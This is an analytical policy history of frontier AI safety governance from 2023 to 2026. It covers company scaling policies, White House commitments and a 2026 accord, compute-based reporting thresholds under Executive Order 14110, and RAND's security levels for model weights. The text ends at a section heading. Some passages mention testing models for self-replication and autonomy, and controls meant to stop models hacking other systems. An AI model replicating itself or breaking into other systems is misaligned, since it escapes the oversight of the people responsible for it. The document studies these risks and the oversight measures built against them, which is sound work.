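Anthropic (2023) had already published a policy of this kind on 19 September, with advice from ARC's evaluation team. It borrowed the idea of numbered levels from the biosafety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model.

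OpenAI followed on 18 December with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quotes Aleksander Madry, who led the work, as saying, "We really need to have science." The framework gave a model separate scores of low, medium, high or critical for hacking, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. The "before" score would come from the most dangerous version its staff could produce, including by fine-tuning it for misuse.

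| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people |
| Dangers tested | Catastrophic misuse; autonomy and replication | Hacking; CBRN weapons; persuasion; autonomy |
| Grading | One safety level for the whole model | A separate score for each danger |
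| Condition for release | Safeguards for the model's level, and at ASL-3 no risk of catastrophe found in thorough red-teaming | "Medium" or lower after safeguards |
| Condition for further development | Security measures for the model's level | "High" or lower after safeguards |

Both policies would cover the virology model that the White House commitments did not. OpenAI explained that its rules would apply when any one danger increased, because abilities improve at different rates. Anthropic's ASL-3 also applied to models with only one dangerous ability.

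OpenAI and Anthropic would have responded somewhat differently if they had found that a model gave real help with a known biological weapon to anyone who had taken an introductory university course. OpenAI would have scored the model "high", so it could keep developing it with suitable security but could not release it until safeguards reduced the score to "medium". Anthropic would probably have placed it at ASL-3, and had promised to pause training at that level until its security made theft unlikely by criminals and expensive even for a state.

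OpenAI also differed from Anthropic by including persuasion among the risks it assessed. A model as persuasive as a leader who can change a whole country's mind would score "high", even if it could provide no information about weapons. Anthropic dealt with misinformation outside its policy, which it reserved for catastrophes that a model caused directly.

Commentators generally welcomed OpenAI's framework but questioned its details. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed it but found it vague in places and thought the critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that its success depended on OpenAI following its spirit instead of gaming the measurements. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called the thresholds too high and asked for a firmer commitment to outside evaluation. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*,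 the chief executive appoints the safety advisory group and can override it, but the board can overrule the chief executive.

The complaint about thresholds was justified. In 2023, one way a model could be rated "critical" for hacking was by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which almost no imaginable model could do. The definition OpenAI applied to Astra in 2026 requires this only for many well-protected critical systems. Astra probably would not have met the original version of this criterion.

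OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. The company does not release a "high" model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a "critical" model needs safeguards during development too. Safeguards during development are useful against accidents like the one at Hugging Face. But "sufficiently minimized" leaves more to the company's judgement than the old rule, which required a score of "medium" or lower.

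Some researchers wanted numerical risk thresholds. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's policy with the British guidance, tentatively suggests making the ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower than the ASL-4 threshold. If a company chose a risk of one in 10,000 a year for ASL-4, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million a year. Numerical thresholds would make companies' policies easier to compare, but no one has a reliable way to measure a one-in-a-million risk of something that has never happened.

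### The arguments over voluntary promises

The best argument for voluntary promises in 2023 was that companies could start immediately, whereas Congress had not passed a law and might take years. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, described the July commitments as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation. The promises also needed only a few companies to sign. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the seven signatories included most of the companies with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier models.

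Voluntary rules also suited the state of the science. Nobody had an accepted test for many of the dangers, and a law that fixed the wrong test could have kept companies using it long after a better one existed. Under voluntary rules, the companies' own specialists could try different methods. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* quotes a Brown University academic who thought such efforts also teach companies how to organise themselves for AI governance. Before any law required it, Anthropic had to decide who would run its tests and what would happen after a bad result.

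Critics replied that the promises were too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken them. The companies promised research on privacy, for example, but not how much. The White House had no penalty for a company that did none and had not arranged for anyone to check. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can create the illusion of action when a company has changed nothing. It may even delay a law if legislators believe the problem is being dealt with. Ee and O'Brien were unsure in 2023 whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation.

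Competition makes all this worse. Let $K$ be the cost to a company of keeping a promise, including lost sales and delays. Let $q$ be the probability that outsiders would notice if it broke the promise, and $R$ the damage to its business if they did. A company that cares only about its own profits will keep the promise when

$K < q \times R$

When nobody checks, the chance $q$ that a broken promise is discovered is small. When a rival is close behind, what a company gives up by keeping a promise, $K$, is large, because a month's delay may lose it the lead. Some executives will keep their promises anyway because they believe in them, but they also answer to investors and employees. If this reasoning is right, companies will tend to keep promises that are easy to keep and visible to outsiders, and neglect those that are difficult or hidden.

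### How companies scored

Wang and colleagues checked what companies had made public by the end of 2024 against the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in July 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

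The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had only had five months to meet its commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
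|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team in every area on the White House list | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies' scores roughly fit the argument about competition. Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps advertise them. All 16 had joined a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had agreed to share non-public information with the government or had tested for all the listed dangers. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights.

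Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but this figure is misleading because companies that made no such content automatically got full marks. The eight that did make it averaged 84 per cent, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, because the study measured disclosure and companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company might have had an excellent security programme and kept it secret for good reason. Wang and colleagues also scored each company's flagship model, whether or not it was more powerful than the industry frontier, so some companies may have lost points for tests that the July wording did not require.

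High scores are also hard to interpret. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, but they are also among the richest companies in the industry and might have done much of this work anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company undermined it in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

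An earlier check by MIT Technology Review reached similar conclusions. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine's reporter contacted the seven original signatories in 2024, and all except Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less evidence of progress on sharing information. The commitments may have helped make these practices normal, but neither study can show how much companies would have done without them. The White House could have made the question much easier to answer by asking each company for a public report after six months, as Wang and colleagues recommend for future commitments.

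### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British guidance, Anthropic called its promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. Few promises in the industry were as clear or as potentially expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

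Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, attributes the new version to lessons from more than two years of using the old one.

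There is a serious argument for the change. If one company stops and its rivals continue, a rival will build the dangerous model anyway, and may be less careful. The company that stopped would also lose funding for safety research and influence over the rest of the industry. An industry-wide pause would avoid this problem, but no single company can promise one.

But every company can make the same argument. If each will stop only when it is comfortably ahead, none will stop in a close race, which is when people are most likely to cut corners. Anthropic saw this danger in 2023 and refused to count rivals' models as part of the existing risk when it judged how much risk a model added, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom". By April 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

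The old pledge may still have done some good. Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it knew whether the model needed them, and the possibility of a delayed release was a strong reason to prepare. The new policy also requires regular risk reports and sets rules for outside review of them, so the public may learn more about the company's models than before. But the company can report a danger without being obliged to stop. Anthropic could replace the pledge this way because it had made the pledge voluntarily and no one outside the company could enforce it.

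### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Four of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had also signed the July 2023 promises. The other two were Nvidia and xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which signed in July 2023, did not sign the accord.

 

According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an external auditor check that the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the results and makes sure the problems are fixed.

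The accord fills two of the gaps in the 2023 commitments. It applies inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident began, and it gives an outsider the job of checking. Deadlines followed two months later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have the board committees meet by then.

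The accord still has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Under the text, the measures could become law "over time", as Biden's White House had hoped the July commitments would.

Secrecy is a further problem. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump's June order created a voluntary process for federal vetting of advanced models before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the framework behind it. The accord could have the same problem, because each company hires its own auditor and the auditor reports to the company's board. Unless the companies or the government publish the findings, outsiders will have little more evidence than Wang and colleagues did.

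## Compulsory reporting: which models were covered and what had to be disclosed

The commitments that companies made in July 2023 left them free to decide what to tell officials about their models, and when. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed three months later, removed some of that freedom. It directed the Commerce Department to require certain developers to report their training plans, security measures and test results, and to require owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. The section gave officials no power to delay or block a model, so its value depended on whether they received useful information early enough to act on it.

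### The definition, clause by clause

The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". Under section 3(k) of the White House order, a model had to meet five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of a model that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | The training material comes from many subjects and sources | A model trained only on chest X-rays |
| Generally uses self-supervision | The data supply their own right answers, as when a model predicts the next word of a document | A spam filter trained on emails that people labelled by hand |
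| Has at least tens of billions of parameters | Parameters are the numbers inside the model, mostly its weights | A chatbot small enough to run on a phone |
| Is applicable across a wide range of contexts | People can use it for many unrelated tasks | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |
| Performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or could easily be modified to do so | The risk may be to security, the national economy, or public health or safety | A large general model that is poor at biology, hacking and deception, and hard to improve |

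A developer can check the conditions on data, method, size and range of use almost immediately, although the size condition, "tens of billions" of parameters, is inexact. Meta released Llama 2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest clearly meets the size condition and the smallest clearly fails it, but the middle one is open to dispute. Any minimum size also excludes smaller models from the definition, however dangerous they are.

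The condition about danger is much harder to apply, because someone has to test the model first. The order also didn't define "easily modified." Presumably the phrase covers fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests, because that is cheap and common, but not retraining most of the model from scratch. Covington, a law firm, found the definition ambiguous enough to suggest that companies ask the government how it would apply the definition.

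Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, since users might get around them and a thief with the weights could remove them. If a developer had kept the chemistry of nerve agents out of the training data, the model might not have qualified on chemical weapons grounds, provided nobody could easily teach it the missing material.

By contrast, OpenAI's December framework based release decisions on a model's score after safeguards. The two approaches are compatible because what the public can do with a model depends on its safeguards, while a government worried about theft also needs to know what the model could do without them.

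"Frontier AI" is a different category from dual-use foundation models. A model is at the frontier only until better ones appear, whether or not it is dangerous, while a dual-use foundation model remains one for as long as it can do the dangerous task. The specialised virology model discussed earlier would not be at the frontier, but it could be a dual-use foundation model because it is large, still has general uses and is very good at a dangerous subject.

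### What companies had to report

| Subject | Required information |
|---|---|
| Training | Current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cyber protection of the training process |
| Weights | Who owns and holds them, and how the company protects them |
| Tests | Red-team results, and what the company has done to meet its safety objectives |
| Computing clusters | Their existence, location and total computing power |

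The requirements in the first three rows applied to companies that were developing such a model or had shown that they intended to. These companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", so officials could learn about a model before its training began. The duty to report clusters covered individuals and organisations of any kind, even those with no plans to train a model. A separate provision dealt with foreign customers who rented computing power from American cloud companies.

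NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report the results of tests based on it. Until the guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had already done on four subjects: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replicating. This interim list omitted chemical and nuclear weapons, even though a model could meet the definition by helping people make either.

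Under the interim text, companies had to report only the results of tests "that the company has conducted", although Covington described the order as requiring red-teaming. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons therefore had no results to send. The rule informed the government about the testing that careful companies did, but it did little to make other companies start. Officials could at least have noticed the missing results and asked about them.

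The order required companies to report to "the Federal Government" without specifying an office. In practice this was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argued that an agency receiving such reports needs to be able to secure, understand and act on them while remaining independent. They suggested sending cyber and biological information to agencies that specialise in those subjects. They also wanted other developers and outside experts to receive information about risks, but not commercially sensitive training details.

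The American law behind the reporting duty keeps companies' answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This protected trade secrets and details that might help an attacker, but it also prevented anyone outside the government from checking whether a company had reported honestly.

### The thresholds and their arithmetic

Officials could not wait for a full assessment of every model before deciding who had to report. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, these limits applied:

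- more than 10²⁶ operations to train any model
- more than 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters that represent DNA or proteins
- a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of machines in one data centre, joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The limits for models are total numbers of operations, while the limit for clusters is a number of operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, and the trade publication CIO Dive reported 10²⁶, a limit for models, as a number of operations per second.

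For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

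GPT-3 is a useful check. It had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI's published figure, cited in Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, is 3.14 × 10²³, about 318 times below the limit. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens:

$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23}$

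The limit is about 119 times that amount. At the roughly sixfold annual growth in the British figures, the largest training runs would grow a hundredfold in a little over two and a half years.

The next table shows how long each amount of training would take on a cluster exactly at the reporting limit. A real cluster never reaches its theoretical maximum, because its chips spend time waiting for data, so the last column assumes 40 per cent of that maximum.

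| Training run | Operations | Time at full speed | Time at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for biological models | 10²³ | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 52 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2.3 hours | 5.8 hours |
| General limit | 10²⁶ | 11.6 days | 29 days |

The cluster limit was set so high that a company with half that much computing power could have trained a model past 10²⁶ operations in about two months without having to report its cluster. The government would still have learned about the model if the company complied.

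The number of chips needed to reach the limit also depends on how their speed is measured. Morrison Foerster cites a maximum of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, so about 50,500 of them would reach the limit. But that speed relies on sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some calculations. Without it, the H100 is about half as fast, and reaching the limit would take about 101,000 chips. The order did not mention sparsity. The Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) excluded it, in effect doubling the number of chips a company could own without reporting.

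### The models the limits covered

A senior administration official told reporters that the 10²⁶ threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation of models. In September 2024, BIS still thought that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds for models or clusters.

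Law firms disagreed about how the compute limits related to the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Covington thought a model had to present a serious risk and also exceed the limit, while Morrison Foerster suggested that any model above the limit would automatically meet the definition. Morrison Foerster's reading is plausible for a general model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but not for many biological models. A model that only handles DNA sequences may have a few billion parameters and a single use, so it could exceed the 10²³ limit without meeting the definition.

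The 2024 proposal mostly avoided this problem by requiring companies to notify BIS of *any* training run above 10²⁶ operations. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models. But the proposal may have created a different gap, because the original limit applied to the total compute used to train a model and the new one applied to a training run. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would exceed the limit in total, but not in either run. BIS counted fine-tuning as training but did not explain whether companies had to add the two together.

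### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Compute is a practical basis for reporting because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argues that early notice gives outside testers time to prepare and lets cyber agencies help protect the training run. Officials can also compare the planned compute with the amount of data and the abilities the company expects, and ask more questions if these do not fit together.

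Two officials working from the same records should also reach the same compute figure, but they are less likely to agree on whether a model "substantially" lowers the barriers to making a weapon. A high reporting threshold exempts small companies, which can't afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

But the same amount of compute buys more ability every year. If algorithms become twice as efficient annually, as Amodei estimated, a company could match a 10²⁶ run of 2023 three years later with

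$10^{26} \div 2^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{25}$

operations, well below the limit. This is a reason to lower the limit over time. BIS, however, expected its updates to keep down the number of companies that had to report, which implies raising it. Both adjustments have a rationale, because a fixed limit misses more and more dangerous models while also including more and more ordinary ones.

Specialised models are another difficulty. The lower biological limit was a sensible attempt to deal with them, but it applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. The virology model would probably escape that limit because its developer fine-tuned it on scientific papers, which are text. It would probably escape the general limit too, because its total compute might be close to GPT-4's. A model trained on weather records with 10²⁶ operations would exceed the general limit even if it could do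 nothing dangerous.

Companies can also work out how to avoid a precise limit. Morrison Foerster expected some to build models just below the threshold, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under an American export limit. A developer could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and lose almost nothing in performance. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, was among those who objected to computing thresholds.

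The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used several times 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. The 2023 official was therefore right that the next generation would cross the reporting threshold. The estimate does not show that Grok-3 was more dangerous than models below the threshold. Epoch had to estimate the figure because xAI had not published it, and one of the main purposes of the reporting duty was to remove that kind of uncertainty for the government.

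The European Union set a lower, less rigid threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can designate models below it. This handles specialised models better but gives officials more discretion.

Compute was a reasonable basis for choosing which companies to question, because covering a harmless model only meant some extra paperwork for the company. It would have been a much worse basis for banning or licensing models, where restricting a harmless model or missing a dangerous one would do far more harm.

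### The legal argument

A President cannot place duties on private companies simply by signing an executive order. The power has to come from the Constitution or from Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, but his order did not cite a particular section. Covington and Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* both identified section 705, which deals with gathering information. The Commerce Department confirmed this in its 2024 proposal, where its argument ran roughly as follows:

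1. Section 705 lets the President demand information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of how well American industry can support national defence.
2. Makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software increasingly use AI, and dual-use foundation models could make their products much better.
3. The government cannot judge whether those models will be available, reliable and secure unless their developers tell it.
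4. The President can therefore require developers to report.

Critics of the first step argued that the Act is about producing things, such as the masks and ventilators the government used it to obtain during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neil Chilson, a technology policy researcher, told a House hearing in March 2024 that the President had no authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies. In his view, the government would be monitoring an entire industry for risks unrelated to production (The Washington Times, 2024).

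This objection is weak against section 705, which explicitly grants the power to gather information. The Institute for Law & AI memo calls the claim that the Act covers only production "legally dubious". The objection would be much stronger if Biden had used the Act to forbid companies from training models.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center paper, Mehra (2025) accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but points out that information collected under it must help the government administer the Act, whose purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence. She argues that Biden's concerns about bias, jobs and ethical development had no clear connection to that purpose, and that AI was not in short supply.

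Her argument about unrelated aims is weaker than it first appears. The passages she quotes on social harms and labelling come from the order's opening sections, which set out policy for the whole government. Section 4.2 requires no information on either subject. The Act also defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. The government can study an industry before a shortage occurs, since one purpose of such a study is to find out whether a shortage is likely.

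Mehra's argument is stronger when she asks for a close connection, or "nexus", between each demand and defence. The Commerce Department had a good answer for cybersecurity, because the armed forces could not safely rely on a model that an enemy could steal or manipulate. Its explanation for biological tests was weaker. It argued that defence companies had to prepare for enemies who might use AI to develop weapons. That is a legitimate government concern, but it has less to do with whether industry can supply the armed forces.

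Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. She acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied it to agency regulations more than to presidential orders. The direct burden looked small. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. But Mehra argues that preparing detailed disclosures could also delay products and help foreign competitors.

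The lack of an end date was perhaps the reporting duty's greatest legal weakness. BIS had usually used section 705 for one-off surveys, and had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994. It now wanted regular reports indefinitely, in peacetime. In its memo, the Institute for Law & AI describes this as unusual and potentially troubling, but rejects the broader claim that Biden had no authority.

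No court settled the matter, as nobody had sued when the Institute for Law & AI published its memo in 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some critics turned to Congress instead. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged lawmakers to consider targeted reforms before renewing the Act.

The argument over applying the Defense Production Act to AI returned in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, which lets the government compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts. Biden had used only Title VII's information powers, and Republicans had called even that overreach. Rozenshtein notes that Biden's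 use of the Act makes it harder for a company to claim that the law does not apply to AI at all.

In *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), Ball and Frazier considered whether the government could force companies to submit models for vetting before release. They thought the Act was an unlikely basis for this, because handing over a model goes well beyond answering questions about it.

### From the first survey to revocation

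The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It did not publish the answers. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report on future large models. Since few if any existing models exceeded the limit, the survey was probably useful mainly for learning about companies' plans and computing clusters.

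On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the survey with a permanent system. Each quarter, companies would email BIS if they had started a large training run or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. For example, a company planning in April to start a large run in September would have to notify BIS by 15 April. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

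A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. BIS also proposed raising the minimum connection speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Machines in two linked buildings could then count as a single cluster, so a company could not avoid reporting by dividing its chips between them.

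BIS accepted comments on the rule until 11 October but had not finished it when Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule only as a proposal. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, when the reporting duty had been in force for just under a year. xAI released Grok-3 four weeks after the revocation.

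### Laws in Europe and the American states

No federal requirement has replaced the duty, but other laws include some of its features. According to Belfield, Annexes IV and XI of the EU AI Act require similar information. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations. It must also test models that pose systemic risk, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. American companies must comply too if they sell models in the EU.

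California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, keeps Biden's figure of 10²⁶ operations but counts fine-tuning towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety frameworks and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting incidents.

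## Control of model weights and computing power

Through the reporting duty, officials learned who held a model's weights and how well the company guarded them, but the duty did not stop anyone else from getting a frontier model. A hostile government or criminal group could steal a company's weights, download published weights, or buy or rent enough computing power to train its own model. In 2023, companies decided for themselves how to guard their weights and whether to publish them, while the US government used export controls to restrict the sale of computing power.

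### What the weights give their holder

A company can refuse a chatbot user's request or close the account, but it cannot monitor someone who has the model's weights, and that person can remove the model's safeguards.

Running a model is also far cheaper than making one. RAND (2024), the final version of a study first published in interim form in October 2023, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, $78 million would pay for about 12 trillion words of output. A thief would also need suitable chips and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its weights fit together, but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

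A rival developer with a chatbot account can still ask the model large numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, mentions claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek used ChatGPT's answers to train its V3 model. A company can watch for suspicious patterns of questions and limit how many each customer asks, but it has no such control over the use of stolen weights.

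### The security pledge and the official guidance

In July 2023, the seven companies promised the White House that they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They would give access only to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

The pledge set no common standard of security. Each company's insider-threat programme had to match the protection it gave its other valuable secrets, so a company with weak protection for all its secrets could protect its weights just as weakly. The companies also did not say which attackers they expected to keep out. The pledge did not strictly apply to the weights of GPT-4, because that model had already been released.

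In October, the UK government advised companies to protect the whole system around a model, including its infrastructure and suppliers. It warned that someone might steal a model before the developer had added important safeguards.

On 27 November, Britain's NCSC and America's CISA, with agencies from more than a dozen other countries, published guidelines for secure AI development. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. They advise developers to work out the likely threats before building anything, check their suppliers, protect the finished model and keep monitoring it. For example, they recommend calculating a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash helps customers detect tampering but not theft, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

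The November guidelines were for developers of any AI system, from a frontier model to a small firm's customer-service tool. They gave sensible general advice, but a frontier company could follow that advice and still not know whether it was safe from a foreign intelligence service.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND tried to match specific security measures to specific attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing employees, tampering with equipment and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of these methods against real organisations. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable to control a device remotely.

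The researchers graded attacks by the resources behind them, from amateur attempts to the most important operations of the most capable states. They then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each grade of attack. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, limited permissions, basic staff training |
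| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and company insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult, approval of sensitive actions by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
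| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The same intelligence agency could be behind the attacks that security levels SL4 and SL5 are each meant to stop. SL4 protects against operations that a leading state could run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 against the handful it considers most important. A company therefore has to judge how badly a state wants its model. If the model becomes more valuable and the security stays the same, the company is less safe.

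The higher levels also require more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has probability $p$ of getting through each layer, and the layers really are independent, the chance of getting through all $n$ layers is

$P = p^n$

If an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer of security, they will get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. Real layers are rarely this independent. An employee with wide access may be able to bypass several at once, and an attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server may bypass them all.

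Defenders have one advantage, which is that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If their size is $S$ and data can leave the system at rate $r$, copying them takes

$T = S \div r$

A thief could copy two terabytes of model weights in about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at a megabyte per second. The slower rate is enough for roughly 170,000 words of text per second, though a popular chatbot may have to send more than that. RAND's experts argued heatedly over limiting transfer rates. Some thought the limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

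They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought that limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. On the higher levels, their views ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder a state's most important operations. The upper levels are therefore much less certain than the numbering suggests. RAND had some reason to be pessimistic, because many of the most advanced state attacks never become public, so the record of known attacks understates what states can do.

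### The OpenAI and Google cases

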